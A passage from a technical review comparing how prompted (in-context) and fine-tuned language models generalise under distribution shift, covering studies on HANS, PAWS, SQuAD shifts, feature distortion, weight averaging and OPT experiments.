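The 2.3-point gap also understates how much GPT-3 loses. MNLI has three labels and HANS has two, so guessing scores 33% on MNLI and 50% on HANS. GPT-3 gets 66% of the way from chance to a perfect score on MNLI, but only 51% on HANS. For RoBERTa the figures are 84% and 54%. On this scale the gaps are 16 points for GPT-3 and 29 for RoBERTa, so RoBERTa's is about twice as large, compared with about five times in raw accuracy.

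The largest difference is on PAWS, where RoBERTa scores below 50% and GPT-3 scores 34 points higher. But only 31% of the Quora pairs in PAWS and 44% of the Wikipedia pairs are paraphrases, so always answering "no" would score 69% on Quora and 56% on Wikipedia. Si and colleagues do not specify which pairs they used, but if they used the Quora pairs, GPT-3 did only about five points better than always answering "no".

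They also varied the prompt and the model:

| Prompted model | Demonstrations | QQP | PAWS | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| code-davinci-002 | 4 | 78.2 | 80.5 | −2.3 |
| code-davinci-002 | 16 | 83.5 | 73.7 | 9.8 |
| text-davinci-001 | 16 | 72.4 | 42.4 | 30.0 |
| text-curie-001 | 16 | 40.1 | 32.1 | 8.0 |

Text-davinci-001, with 175 billion parameters, scores barely higher on PAWS than the fine-tuned models. Prompting a very large model is therefore not enough to avoid the shortcut. Text-curie-001, with 6.7 billion parameters, has the smallest gap between the two tests of the three models at 16 demonstrations, but only because it does badly on both.

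With 16 demonstrations instead of 4, code-davinci-002 did better on QQP and worse on PAWS. This is consistent with QQP examples teaching the overlap shortcut through a prompt as well as through fine-tuning. But this is a single comparison, and a different random choice of examples might reverse the result.

GPT-3's lead over RoBERTa on AdvGLUE was partly because the benchmark's attacks targeted RoBERTa. Si and colleagues also tested two fine-tuned models that the attacks did not target, ALBERT and DeBERTa, which scored 61.6% and 62.1%. GPT-3 led RoBERTa by 17.6 points but DeBERTa by only 7.2. On one of the five tasks, deciding whether a sentence answers a question, ALBERT scored 63.8% and GPT-3 scored 57.4%.

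The contrast sets are the best evidence for GPT-3 in this study, partly because they were not built from any model's errors. On BoolQ and IMDb, GPT-3 and the fine-tuned model score within a point of each other on the original items, but GPT-3 is about nine points more accurate on the edited ones. A lower starting score therefore can't explain GPT-3's smaller drop in accuracy, though it partly does on HANS.

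### HANS by type of overlap

HANS covers three forms of the shortcut, each narrower than the one before. A model may accept any hypothesis made of the premise's words (lexical overlap), any unbroken run of those words (subsequence), or any complete clause or phrase (constituent). Si and colleagues give GPT-3's accuracy separately for each:

| Form | Item on which the shortcut fails | Entailed pairs | Other pairs |
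|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | The doctor was paid by the actor. / The doctor paid the actor. | 87.9 | 96.9 |
| Subsequence | The doctor near the actor danced. / The actor danced. | 84.0 | 53.7 |
| Constituent | If the artist slept, the actor ran. / The artist slept. | 87.2 | 42.2 |

GPT-3 has no trouble with the broadest form of the shortcut. On the other two forms, it is 30 and 45 points less accurate when the shortcut gives the wrong answer than when it gives the right one, and on constituents its accuracy in the wrong-answer cases is below chance. These gaps are not visible in its 75.3% average. GPT-3 still does far better on non-entailed pairs than the small BERT model that McCoy and colleagues fine-tuned, which averaged 16%, 4% and 16% on the three forms. Si and colleagues published no such breakdown for RoBERTa.

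They think that GPT-3's remaining shortcuts most likely come from pretraining, and the MNLI counts support this. Only 2,419 of the 392,702 training pairs have a hypothesis made entirely of the premise's words. A random prompt of 16 examples has about a 9% chance of containing at least one of these pairs, so the prompt is very unlikely to have taught GPT-3 to rely on word overlap. The fine-tuned models had all 2,419 in their training data, and 89% of those pairs support the shortcut.

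### Do demonstrations only identify the task?

Si and colleagues also tested whether demonstrations have to match the test data. They used MRQA, a collection of datasets in which a model reads a passage and answers a question about it, with six datasets as source domains and six others as target domains. The score is F1, which gives partial credit for answers that share words with the correct one. One prompt had eight examples from the source domains, and the others each had eight from the target dataset being tested. The reported average on the target datasets is 77.2 for both kinds of prompt, although the six individual scores for the source prompt average 77.9. The source prompt did better on four of the six datasets. A RoBERTa model fine-tuned on the source domains fell from 81.6 on those domains to 62.1 on the target datasets.

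Si and colleagues suggest that demonstrations mainly specify the task and tell the model little about the inputs. On this account, GPT-3 could already answer questions about a passage after pretraining, and eight examples from any domain are enough to show that the prompt calls for a short answer. A model that learns so little from its demonstrations would also have little opportunity to pick up their shortcuts. *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context* (2023) calls this use of demonstrations task recognition and contrasts it with task learning, in which the model learns a new mapping from inputs to labels.

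The main support for the account comes from *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (2022), in which Min, Lyu and colleagues replaced the correct labels in the demonstrations with random ones. Performance fell by only 0 to 5 points across six models, the largest of them GPT-3. It should have fallen much further if the models had been learning the mapping from inputs to labels from their prompts. They still seemed able to match inputs to the right labels, so they must have learned the mapping in pretraining. Min and colleagues inferred that ICL may fail on tasks whose mapping a model has not already learned.

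Another of their experiments conflicts with Si and colleagues' version. Accuracy fell by 3 to 16 points in most settings when they replaced the inputs with random sentences from an unrelated corpus and kept the same set of labels. So the inputs in a prompt do carry information, at least for the two smaller models in that experiment. The MRQA result is consistent with this, because the source and target prompts both consist of questions about passages. Demonstrations can apparently come from another domain, but not from arbitrary text.

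Later work found that larger models do learn from the labels. In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Wei and colleagues (2023) flipped every label in the demonstrations but scored answers against the correct labels, so a model that follows the flipped labels scores below 50%. Text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% to 22.5%. The original GPT-3 models never fell clearly below chance, which agrees with Min and colleagues' findings. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023) reports that flipped labels usually make the open model families LLaMa and Falcon significantly worse too.

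Wei and colleagues also replaced the labels with "Foo" and "Bar". Code-davinci-002, the model Si and colleagues used, still scored over 80% on RTE, a two-label inference test, while its predecessor scored around chance. Nothing in pretraining could have linked "Foo" to entailment, so code-davinci-002 must have learned the link from the prompt. For this model, then, demonstrations do more than identify the task.

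The weaker claim that the model already has the concept of entailment, and learns from the prompt only which word stands for it, may still be true. In support of this, Wei and colleagues found that when they scrambled the input words so that the sentences lost their meaning, even the largest models did no better than chance on almost every dataset. But code-davinci-002 beat chance by 19 points at classifying lists of 16 numbers by a hidden linear rule, which it can't have known in advance because the experimenters drew a new rule at random for every prompt.

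A model can also learn labels from one domain and apply them in another. In another experiment with "Foo" and "Bar", Wei and colleagues took the demonstrations from one set of film reviews and the test items from another. Text-ada-001, the smallest model, scored 54%, compared with 80% when both came from the first set. Text-davinci-001 scored 93% either way. The equal scores on MRQA therefore don't prove that GPT-3 learned only the task. Robustness to a new domain also doesn't guarantee robustness to a shortcut, since text-davinci-001 lost 30 points between QQP and PAWS.

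A model can have both task recognition and task learning abilities, to different degrees. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024) found in *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning* that the two abilities compete during pretraining, and that models with more of this competition do worse at in-context learning. The balance matters for shortcuts because a model that learns from its demonstrations can also learn their biases.

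### Size, pretraining and number of examples

Si and colleagues used a RoBERTa with 123 million weights in some tests and one with 354 million in the others. Text-davinci-001 has about 500 times as many weights as the larger RoBERTa, and the size of code-davinci-002 is unknown. The models' pretraining data also differed. The fine-tuned models were trained on 392,702 MNLI pairs or 363,846 QQP pairs, while GPT-3 was given 16 demonstrations. Any of these differences could give GPT-3 a smaller gap even if prompting itself had no advantage.

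Size and pretraining make a large difference among fine-tuned models too. The small BERT that McCoy and colleagues trained on MNLI averages about 55% on HANS. Si and colleagues report 71.4% for the larger BERT (340 million weights) and 77.1% for RoBERTa, which is about the same size but had more pretraining. The two teams trained their models separately, so other details may have contributed. On MRQA, a fine-tuned T5 averages 69.7 on the target domains after training on only one of the source datasets. That is halfway between RoBERTa's 62.1 and GPT-3's 77.2.

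Si and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know whether the small gap comes from prompting, the training data, the training objective or the architecture. Finding out requires prompting and fine-tuning the same model with the same examples, as Mosbach and colleagues later did with OPT.

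## Question answering across 350 models: what fine-tuning does to existing robustness

Si and colleagues compared one GPT-3 model with a few fine-tuned ones on tests aimed at known weaknesses. Awadalla and colleagues ran a broader comparison on ordinary question answering, using more than 350 models with 11 million to 175 billion weights. Prompted models again did better on unfamiliar datasets than the trend among fine-tuned models predicts, but the best prompted model was no more accurate there than the best fine-tuned one. Awadalla and colleagues also found that individual models lost effective robustness as they were fine-tuned on more data. This suggests that the robustness comes from pretraining and that fine-tuning reduces it.

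### Fifteen natural shifts

The adaptation data is SQuAD, and the 15 OOD tests are other question sets, with passages from sources such as CNN articles, medical papers, film plots, science textbooks and English exams from China. Awadalla and colleagues call the shifts natural because the tests were not made by altering existing items.

Miller, Krauth and colleagues (2020) built four of the sets for *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models*. They repeated SQuAD's procedure, with nearly the same instructions and pay for crowdworkers, on new Wikipedia articles, New York Times articles, Reddit posts and Amazon reviews. More than 100 SQuAD models lost an average of 3.8 F1 points on the Times, 14.0 on Reddit and 17.4 on Amazon. The new passages were not much harder for people. Members of the research team, who answered about 1,000 questions from each set, lost only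 0.1, 2.9 and 3.0 points.

The other 11 sets differ from SQuAD in more than their source text. Human scores on one of them, NewsQA, differ from those on SQuAD by 10 points, so a raw drop in accuracy partly reflects a different kind of question. Effective robustness, the distance above the fine-tuned trend, is less sensitive to this because a harder test also lowers the trend.

### One trend, and the models above it

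For standard fine-tuning, Awadalla and colleagues added a span-prediction head, a new layer that picks out the answer in the passage, and updated every weight. For prompt fine-tuning, they added no layer and trained the model to write the answer as text. They tested ICL with one or four SQuAD examples in the prompt, and zero-shot performance with none.

Models with a span-prediction head followed a single trend between SQuAD score and average OOD score, whatever their architecture. Among fine-tuned BERT and GPT-2 models, size made little difference to effective robustness. Training fewer weights, with either LoRA or adapters (small trainable layers inserted into a frozen network), did not improve it. RXF and FreeLB, two training methods designed to improve robustness, had no noticeable effect either.

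The zero-shot and ICL models lay well above this trend. But the fine-tuned model with the highest SQuAD score beat the best ICL model by more than 10 points on SQuAD and roughly matched it on the out-of-distribution datasets. The ICL model's score dropped less because it was lower on SQuAD to begin with.

Some datasets departed from the average. On the new Wikipedia questions, nearly all models scored about as well as on SQuAD. On SearchQA, which pairs *Jeopardy!* questions with web search results, prompting had no robustness advantage except in GPT-J and the largest OPT model. On DROP, fine-tuned models improved quickly once they passed about 70 F1 on SQuAD, so a single straight line fits their results poorly.

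The comparison between ICL and fine-tuning has two weaknesses. ICL needs a generative model, so the prompted results come from models such as GPT-J and OPT, while many of the fine-tuned results come from BERT, RoBERTa and similar models. Awadalla and colleagues acknowledge that these architectures were pretrained on different data. The prompts also limited each demonstration's passage to 100 tokens and the test passage to 200, so any answer beyond the cut was missing, which may have lowered ICL's scores.

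Awadalla and colleagues fine-tuned models with a span-prediction head for two passes over the full SQuAD training set, and GPT-style models for five. They repeated RoBERTa's fine-tuning six times with different data orders and head initialisations, and its effective robustness barely changed. That does not rule out an effect of training length or learning rate. In *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, a study of image classification, Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021) found two learning rates whose results differed by 0.3 points on the in-distribution test but by up to 8 points on shifted ones. A different fine-tuning recipe might therefore have changed the trend.

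### More examples, less robustness

Studying changes within a single model avoids the problem of comparing model families. Awadalla and colleagues fine-tuned models on between 16 and 1,024 SQuAD examples. Models with a new span-prediction head stayed close to the trend for full fine-tuning. Prompt fine-tuned models were above it, especially GPT-2 XL and GPT-Neo 1.3B, which each have more than a billion weights. As the number of examples rose from 16 to 1,024, these two models' SQuAD scores improved but their effective robustness fell.

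The amount of training also increased with the number of examples. These models each made ten passes over their data, so a model with 16 examples processed 160 items in training and a model with 1,024 processed 10,240. The model with 16 examples may have been robust because training had hardly changed it. The result fits the idea that fine-tuning erodes robustness from pretraining, but it doesn't separate the effect of narrow data from that of more training.

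### How fine-tuning can distort good features

*Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar et al., 2022) proposes a mechanism by which fine-tuning can reduce robustness. A network's features are the internal numbers it computes from an input, and its head turns them into an answer. The paper compares full fine-tuning with linear probing, which freezes the features and trains only a new head.

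They analyse a network with two linear layers:

f(x) = vᵀBx

Here x is the input, B is the matrix that turns it into features, and v is the head. Let each row of X be a training input and let Y hold the correct answers. For squared error, the gradient with respect to B is

2v(XBᵀv − Y)ᵀX

Each row of every update to B is therefore a linear combination of the training inputs. If a direction u is orthogonal to all of them, then Xu = 0 and training never changes Bu. Fine-tuning changes the features for inputs like the training data but not in directions the data does not cover, and the head adapts to the changed features.

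An invented example with two input numbers and one feature shows how fine-tuning can damage robustness. The correct answer is 2x₁ + 2x₂. Pretraining has produced the feature x₁ + x₂, which is ideal because multiplying it by a head weight of v = 2 gives the right answer for every input. In the adaptation data, however, x₂ is always 0.

Linear probing keeps the feature fixed and raises v until the training answers are right, at v = 2. The model is then also right when x₂ is not 0.

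Fine-tuning starts with a new head v, set to 0, say, and changes both v and the weight on x₁, which starts at 1. It leaves the weight on x₂ at 1, because x₂ is 0 in every example. Training stops when v times the weight on x₁ equals 2. With very small steps, the square of that weight minus the square of v stays at 1, so training ends with v at about 1.25 and the weight on x₁ at about 1.60. The model now computes 2x₁ + 1.25x₂. It makes no errors on data like its training examples, but when x₁ is 0 its answers are more than a third too low.

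Starting fine-tuning from the head that linear probing found, v = 2, would help, because the training error there is already zero and fine-tuning changes nothing. Kumar and colleagues recommend this two-step method, linear probing followed by fine-tuning. Stopping early would not help, because v rises steadily from 0 to 1.25 and the error on x₂ is smallest at the end.

A more general theorem covers linear networks. If the pretrained features are good and the test data includes directions missing from the training data, the fine-tuned model's OOD error stays above a lower bound throughout training. The bound rises as the starting head gets further from the ideal one. As the features approach perfection, linear probing's OOD error becomes negligible compared with fine-tuning's. When the features are imperfect, fine-tuning has lower ID error than linear probing because it can correct them.

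Kumar and colleagues then tested real networks on images. These are average accuracies over six ID tests and ten OOD tests:

| Method | ID | OOD |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 85.1 | 59.3 |
| Linear probing | 82.9 | 66.2 |
| Linear probing, then fine-tuning | 85.7 | 68.9 |

Fine-tuning reached only 61.3% OOD accuracy, against 67.1% for linear probing, even when the learning rate and stopping point were chosen using OOD accuracy. Linear probing's advantage depended on the theory's conditions. Fine-tuning did better on CIFAR-10.1, a near copy of the training distribution (92.3% against 82.7%), and on a set of shifted animal photos when the pretrained model was weaker (71% against 66%).

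The measured features fit the theory less closely. With a better pretrained model, fine-tuning moved the features of ID animal photos by an average distance of 0.0188 and those of OOD photos by 0.0167. The OOD features moved less, as predicted, but still 89% as far as the ID features. In the linear model, features in the untrained directions do not move at all.

The theory also assumes that pretraining produced features useful for both the ID and the OOD data, for instance because the pretraining data included both kinds of input. The test data are then OOD relative to the adaptation data but may not be OOD relative to the pretraining data.

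### Does the explanation carry over to language models?

Feature distortion would explain why Awadalla and colleagues' few-shot models were more robust with prompt fine-tuning than with a span-prediction head. Prompt fine-tuning keeps the pretrained output layer instead of training a new one from random weights, so the features need to change less.

LoRA and adapters freeze the original weights, but the features can still change. LoRA, for example, adds a correction that changes the numbers computed from the input. The failure of these methods to improve robustness is therefore not the counterexample it appears to be. *Understanding Linear Probing then Fine-tuning Language Models from NTK Perspective* (Tomihari and Sato, 2024) shows that LoRA approximates full fine-tuning in a linear model like Kumar and colleagues'.

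Tomihari and Sato also tested the two-step method on a language model with several text datasets, and it changed the features less than ordinary fine-tuning did. They give two reasons, based on an analysis that approximates training as a small change around the starting weights. First, the model makes smaller errors after linear probing, so fine-tuning has less to correct. Second, probing makes the head's weights larger. The change in features grows in proportion to the size of those weights, while the resulting change in output grows with the square of that size. A larger head can therefore correct the output with a smaller change to the features.

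A large change in features may be a symptom of poor pretraining as well as a cause of poor generalisation. In *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, Yang and Park (2026) trained 278 small transformers, differing only in random seed, on statements about geometric relations between 5,175 cities. They then fine-tuned each one to calculate angles between lines joining cities. The four cities in each fine-tuning question were either all in the Americas or all elsewhere, while the OOD questions mixed the two groups.

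The networks had similar pretraining losses, but their best OOD accuracy ranged from 7% to 50%. Those whose weights changed least in fine-tuning tended to generalise best (correlation −0.40), as feature distortion predicts. But when Yang and Park restricted how far the internal representations could move, networks with poor representations still did not generalise. Most of these networks had learned the training task well under ordinary fine-tuning, but now they struggled with it because they needed to change their representations to fit the data.

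To test whether the representations themselves mattered, Yang and Park trained two poor networks to reproduce the internal states of a good one. OOD accuracy rose to 28% and 27%, whereas imitating the good network's outputs gave no improvement. The method also worked on Pythia-160M, a small language model. Its OOD accuracy on questions that require two linked facts was 40.3%, compared with 25.6% when it was trained towards its own earlier states. Preserving features is therefore useful when they already suit the task, which agrees with Kumar and colleagues' result for the weaker image model.

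The damage done by updating a model's weights also depends on the type of training. *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) compares supervised fine-tuning, which trains on example answers, with reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers. In its experiments on language models, supervised fine-tuning quickly introduced highly specialised features, while reinforcement learning largely preserved the original ones and generalised better. Disabling a small set of features made the reinforcement-trained models worse, and amplifying the same features in the original models improved performance on unseen tasks.

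Fine-tuning can damage a model's ability to learn from a prompt. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting In-Context Learning* (Lee, Sohn and Lee, 2026) proves this for a simplified transformer that predicts a number from d input numbers. After pretraining on many such tasks, the model can learn a new one from demonstrations. Lee and colleagues then fine-tune it to do one task without demonstrations. If they update all its attention weights, it does that task perfectly, apart from unavoidable noise. But given unlimited demonstrations of the same task or its exact opposite, it does no better than a model that always answers zero.

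Updating only the value matrix, which controls what information attention passes on, avoids most of this damage. With 16 input numbers and no demonstrations, the remaining avoidable error is 10% of that of a model that always predicts zero. With unlimited demonstrations, it is 0.25%. Adding demonstrations to the fine-tuning objective removes the error on the trained task but quadruples it on the opposite task, to 1%.

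### Averaging the old and new weights

If fine-tuning damages useful features, moving part of the way back towards the original weights might restore them. Wortsman and colleagues did this with CLIP, a model pretrained to match images with captions. CLIP can classify an image without fine-tuning by comparing it with captions such as "a photo of a lemon". They fine-tuned it on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photos, and averaged each weight before and after:

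θ = (1 − α)θ₀ + αθ₁

In this formula, θ₀ is the original weights and θ₁ is the fine-tuned weights. The recommended value is α = 0.5 when there is no better information. The shifted score below is an average over five other image sets, including sketches and photos of objects in unusual scenes.

| CLIP model | ImageNet | Shifted sets |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 76.6 | 73.4 |
| Fine-tuned | 86.2 | 68.6 |
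| Average of the two | 86.8 | 76.9 |

Fine-tuning raised accuracy by 9.6 points on ImageNet but lowered it by 4.8 points on the shifted sets. Averaging the original and fine-tuned weights kept the gain and more than reversed the loss. This is surprising, because averaging two networks trained from separate random starts usually gives a network no better than chance. Here the fine-tuned weights started from the original ones, and accuracy stayed high along the straight line between them. Wortsman and colleagues also found that when only the final layer was fine-tuned, the original model was more confident on shifted images and the fine-tuned model was more confident on ImageNet, so each tended to have more influence where it was more accurate.

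The method has had mixed results in language models. Dang, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models*, fine-tuned small Gemma and Qwen models on maths problems. The models became more likely to solve a problem in one attempt, but their answers became less varied, and they eventually became less likely to solve it at least once in many attempts. Averaging the final weights with those from early in fine-tuning almost completely reversed this loss and improved the success rate on one attempt. Averaging also improved both success rates on competition maths problems for a larger Qwen model fine-tuned on a mixture of maths, science and coding. But both sets of weights came from fine-tuned models, so the results don't show that returning towards the pretrained weights helps.

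In *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025) averaged the weights of language models with those of the versions they started from. They counted the questions that a model got right before and wrong after, corrected for guessing. For Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and OpenThinker3-7B, mixing in even a small share of the earlier weights made performance worse, severely for OpenThinker3-7B. OpenThinker-7B improved slightly overall but also lost some correct answers. They suggest that further training had moved these models' weights too far for averaging to work, or that two sets of weights were too few.

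They also found less forgetting than they expected from earlier work. It was usually low to moderate, and some of it was a failure to follow instructions. For example, their coding models sometimes put the answer to a factual question inside program code. A few examples in the prompt reduced the problem, so the knowledge was still there. A better prompt may likewise recover some of the accuracy that fine-tuned models lose on unfamiliar tests.

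## The same model prompted and fine-tuned: OPT on HANS, and shortcuts learned from the prompt

The studies so far compared prompted and fine-tuned models that also differed in size, pretraining or number of examples. Mosbach and colleagues removed those differences by applying both methods to the same OPT models, with 16 examples each. At every model size, fine-tuning did about as well as ICL on the shifted test, or better. This result may not extend to newer models, because OPT is a weak in-context learner. But in other experiments, prompted models also followed shortcuts, including some they picked up from the prompt, which also counts against a general advantage for ICL.

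### Seven models and sixteen examples

The seven OPT models range from 125 million to 30 billion parameters and were all pretrained on the same data. Mosbach and colleagues taught each model natural language inference with 16 examples from either RTE, which has two labels, or MNLI, from which they removed the neutral examples so that it also had two. They tested out-of-distribution generalisation on the lexical-overlap part of HANS, where every hypothesis uses only words from the premise.

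Both methods are sensitive to the choice of examples, so Mosbach and colleagues drew ten sets of 16, balanced between the labels, and averaged the results. For ICL, they used a GPT-3-style prompt with "Yes" and "No" as the answer words. For the other method, they used pattern-based fine-tuning with the same answer words and updated every weight.

They also tried to teach the models paraphrase detection with QQP and tested them on PAWS, but most of the models never learned the task. With 16 QQP demonstrations, OPT 30B averaged 42.0% on QQP and 49.8% on PAWS, while always giving the more common answer would score 63.2% and 71.8%. Only 10 of the 70 fine-tuned models beat that baseline on QQP. Generalisation can't be measured in a model that hasn't learned the task, so only the inference results bear on the question.

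### At equal size, no advantage for prompting

During fine-tuning, copies of the model's weights, called checkpoints, are saved, and the experimenter picks one to test. Mosbach and colleagues tested both the checkpoint most accurate on the original dataset (ID) and the one most accurate on HANS (OOD). The table gives fine-tuning's lead over ICL on HANS, in percentage points, for models of the same size.

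| OPT model | RTE, chosen by ID | RTE, chosen by OOD | MNLI, chosen by ID | MNLI, chosen by OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3B | +2 | +3 | +1 | +5 |
| 2.7B | +3 | +11 | +1 | +4 |
| 6.7B | +12 | +15 | +9 | +12 |
| 13B | +11 | +14 | +8 | +11 |
| 30B | −2 | +6 | 0 | +10 |

When models are selected by ID accuracy, fine-tuning clearly beats ICL at 6.7B and 13B, and the two methods are about level at the other sizes. Fine-tuning leads at those two sizes because ICL barely works on HANS below 30B. Mosbach and colleagues report the average accuracy of the prompted 30B model, and the other accuracies given here are estimates made by adding the published differences to it. With examples from RTE, the prompted 13B model scores about 53% on HANS, where guessing scores 50%, and the fine-tuned 13B model scores about 64%. The prompted 30B model scores 60.5%.

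The MNLI figures are more telling, because here the prompted models had clearly learned the original task:

| OPT model and method | MNLI | HANS |
|---|---|---|
| 13B, prompted | 73 | 53 |
| 13B, fine-tuned | 70 | 61 |
| 30B, prompted | 71 | 57 |
| 30B, fine-tuned | 65 | 57 |

At both sizes, prompting gives the higher MNLI score and the larger drop from MNLI to HANS. The prompted 13B model loses about 20 points, and the fine-tuned one about 10. Si and colleagues found the opposite pattern for GPT-3 and RoBERTa.

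The same data also show how their pattern could arise. The larger RoBERTa that they fine-tuned has about 350 million weights. A fine-tuned OPT of that size scores close to chance on HANS, and the prompted 30B model beats it by 9 points with RTE and 7 with MNLI. The difference is mostly due to size, since fine-tuned OPT models stay near 50% up to 2.7B and then improve sharply. Testing only those two models would therefore make prompting seem to generalise better.

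Mosbach and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning OPT 30B beats prompting it both in-domain and OOD, but their results don't support this. At 30B, fine-tuning leads OOD only when the checkpoint is chosen by HANS accuracy, and the prompted model is 6 to 10 points ahead on MNLI. Their more modest claim, that fine-tuning does at least as well as prompting OOD at equal model size, is consistent with the results.

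Fine-tuning also has more room to improve, since it can use more examples than fit in OPT's context window. Mosbach and colleagues used up to 128. Extra examples raised ID accuracy in the smallest models but left HANS accuracy low, while in the larger models they raised both. Awadalla and colleagues found that extra SQuAD examples reduced effective robustness, but they did their few-shot fine-tuning on much smaller models. Effective robustness can also fall while OOD accuracy rises, if OOD accuracy rises by less than the trend predicts from the gain in ID accuracy.

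The result held up in Pythia, another family of open models, all pretrained on the same data. With 16 RTE examples and checkpoints chosen by ID accuracy, fine-tuning led ICL on HANS by 2 points at 410M, 5 at 1.4B, 0 at 2.8B, 8 at 6.9B and 6 at 12B. Prompted Pythia models hardly improved with size, with the 12B model scoring only about 5 points higher on HANS than the 410M one. This replication therefore has the same limitation as the original, because it compares fine-tuned models with prompted models that are close to guessing.

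### Which checkpoint to test

The choice of checkpoint matters this much because accuracy on HANS can swing widely during a single run, and some runs change abruptly after about 75 training steps. ID accuracy predicts these swings poorly. Only the largest models generalised well when Mosbach and colleagues chose checkpoints by ID accuracy, but smaller ones did too when they chose by HANS accuracy. For example, 7 of the 10 runs of the 2.7B model fine-tuned on RTE scored at least as high on HANS as on RTE. Taking the last checkpoint often worked well for models fine-tuned on RTE but usually worked badly for those fine-tuned on MNLI.

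Choosing by HANS accuracy flatters fine-tuning. It uses the test labels to pick the best of many versions of the model and then reports that version's score on the same test. ICL has no checkpoints, but it does have something similar to choose from, namely the demonstrations. With MNLI demonstrations, the prompted 30B model averages 56.7% on HANS over the ten sets, and the best set gives 72.3%. Fine-tuning with the HANS-chosen checkpoint averages about 67%. So an experimenter who picked the prompt by HANS accuracy as well could have reported a lead for ICL. (Fine-tuning would also gain if the experimenter picked its best set of examples.)

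Choosing a checkpoint by OOD accuracy takes very little data, which makes it less artificial than it may seem. Mosbach and colleagues fine-tuned OPT 13B on three different samples of 128 inference examples, and scored the checkpoints on all the OOD items and on 50 random ones. The two scores correlated at 0.99. That is surprisingly high, since an accuracy of 70% measured on 50 items has a standard error of about 6.5 points. The correlation is high because good and bad checkpoints differ by far more than that, and because every checkpoint was scored on the same 50 items, so an unusually easy sample raises all the scores together.

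Someone who can label 50 items of the kind a model will be given can therefore choose a checkpoint that handles them. But that person already knows what the shift is, and could also add the items to the training data or put some in the prompt. If nobody foresaw the shift, checkpoints can only be chosen by ID accuracy, so the relevant columns are the ones for checkpoints chosen that way.

### How well OPT represents later models

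OPT's ICL scores are low compared with those of other large models, even on the same part of HANS. With 16 MNLI demonstrations, code-davinci-002 scores 92% on lexical overlap, averaged over the two figures that Si and colleagues give. OPT 30B scores 57% with the same number of demonstrations, although it had the easier, two-label version of MNLI. It generalised well in only 4 of its 10 runs.

Mueller, Webson and colleagues (2023), in *In-context Learning Generalizes, But Not Always Robustly*, gave larger models eight MNLI demonstrations and tested them on 100 HANS items of each type and label. On lexical overlap, Llama 2 (70 billion parameters) averaged 92% over the two labels, and Google's PaLM (540 billion) averaged 96%. Neither model had any training after pretraining, so instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, can't explain their advantage over OPT.

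A model doesn't have to be large to do well on HANS either. In *Exploring Explanations Improves the Robustness of In-Context Learning*, Honda and Oka (2025) prompted five newer models with eight SNLI demonstrations, and the models scored between 73% and 88% on HANS as a whole. The smallest, DeepSeek-R1-8B, scored 75% with about a quarter of OPT 30B's parameters, though all five models had extensive training after pretraining. Ghosh and colleagues also report that ICL ability varies widely within model families, and that a larger or newer model is sometimes worse than others in its family.

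Mosbach and colleagues chose OPT partly because OpenAI did not disclose how its fine-tuning service for GPT-3 worked. They also wanted models without instruction tuning, which would have made in-context learning and fine-tuning harder to distinguish. They lacked the resources to run OPT's 175-billion-parameter version, but expected the trends to continue in larger models.

That is plausible for fine-tuning, but the study can't show it for the comparison between ICL and fine-tuning. The OPT results refute the idea that ICL is more robust in every model, but they don't show what 16 fine-tuning examples would do to a model that already scores 92% when prompted. Fine-tuning might preserve or raise that accuracy, or lower it if Kumar and colleagues' account of feature distortion applies.

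### Demonstrations that fit two rules

Prompted models also follow shortcuts, which is the second argument against ICL being especially robust. Mueller and colleagues built prompts in which a grammatical rule and a shortcut both fit every demonstration, then tested models on sentences where the two give different answers.

In one task, the model turns a statement into a yes/no question. A demonstration might turn "The yaks near my salamanders have amused your unicorn" into "Have the yaks near my salamanders amused your unicorn?" The grammatical rule is to move the main auxiliary verb to the front. In the demonstrations, the main auxiliary is also the first one, so the shortcut "move the first auxiliary" works just as well. For the OOD item "My zebras that have admired the newt haven't observed the peacocks," the rule gives "Haven't my zebras that have admired the newt observed the peacocks?"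 and the shortcut gives "Have my zebras that admired the newt haven't observed the peacocks?"

In the other task, the model changes past-tense verbs to the present tense. The nouns in each demonstration are either all singular or all plural, so the model could make each verb agree with its subject or with the nearest noun. For "The yak upon my ravens entertained her zebras", agreement with the subject gives "entertains", while agreement with the nearest noun gives "entertain".

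Each prompt had up to eight demonstrations, and each test had 100 items. A model that used only the shortcut would score 100% on in-distribution (ID) items and 0% on out-of-distribution (OOD) items. All the models except text-davinci-001 and GPT-3.5 Turbo did well on ID items, but their OOD accuracy varied widely.

Size did not explain the variation. The 34-billion-weight CodeLlama, which is Llama 2 trained further on 500 billion tokens of code, clearly beat the 70-billion-weight Llama 2 on question formation and roughly matched it on tense. Llama 2 beat PaLM, which is almost eight times larger. Among the GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 models, code-davinci-002 generalised best, and Mueller and colleagues estimate that about a fifth of its pretraining data was code. They suggest that training on programs, which have nested structures and variables that must be tracked over long distances, also helps a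 model with grammar.

This is only a correlation. Nobody trained the same model with and without code, and the make-up of OpenAI's training data is an estimate. Mueller and colleagues used the version of CodeLlama that did best in preliminary tests. That version had also been fine-tuned on worked examples, while the Llama 2 model had not. They also report, with similar caution, that text-davinci-003, which OpenAI trained with reinforcement learning on human feedback, did consistently worse OOD than related models fine-tuned on human demonstrations.

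The models' mistakes suggest that some shortcuts come from the prompt and others from pretraining. In the tense task, most errors make the verb agree with the nearest noun, a shortcut that the prompt allowed. In question formation, most errors move whichever auxiliary is not negated, producing "Has the unicorn that has entertained the newts observed the yak?" from a sentence whose main verb was "hasn't observed". The demonstrations contradict this shortcut, since half their verbs are negative. Mueller and colleagues think the models generally prefer more common forms, and questions probably begin with "has" more often than with "hasn't". If so, the models learned this shortcut in pretraining, and eight demonstrations were too few to override it.

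### Explanations that make a shortcut worse

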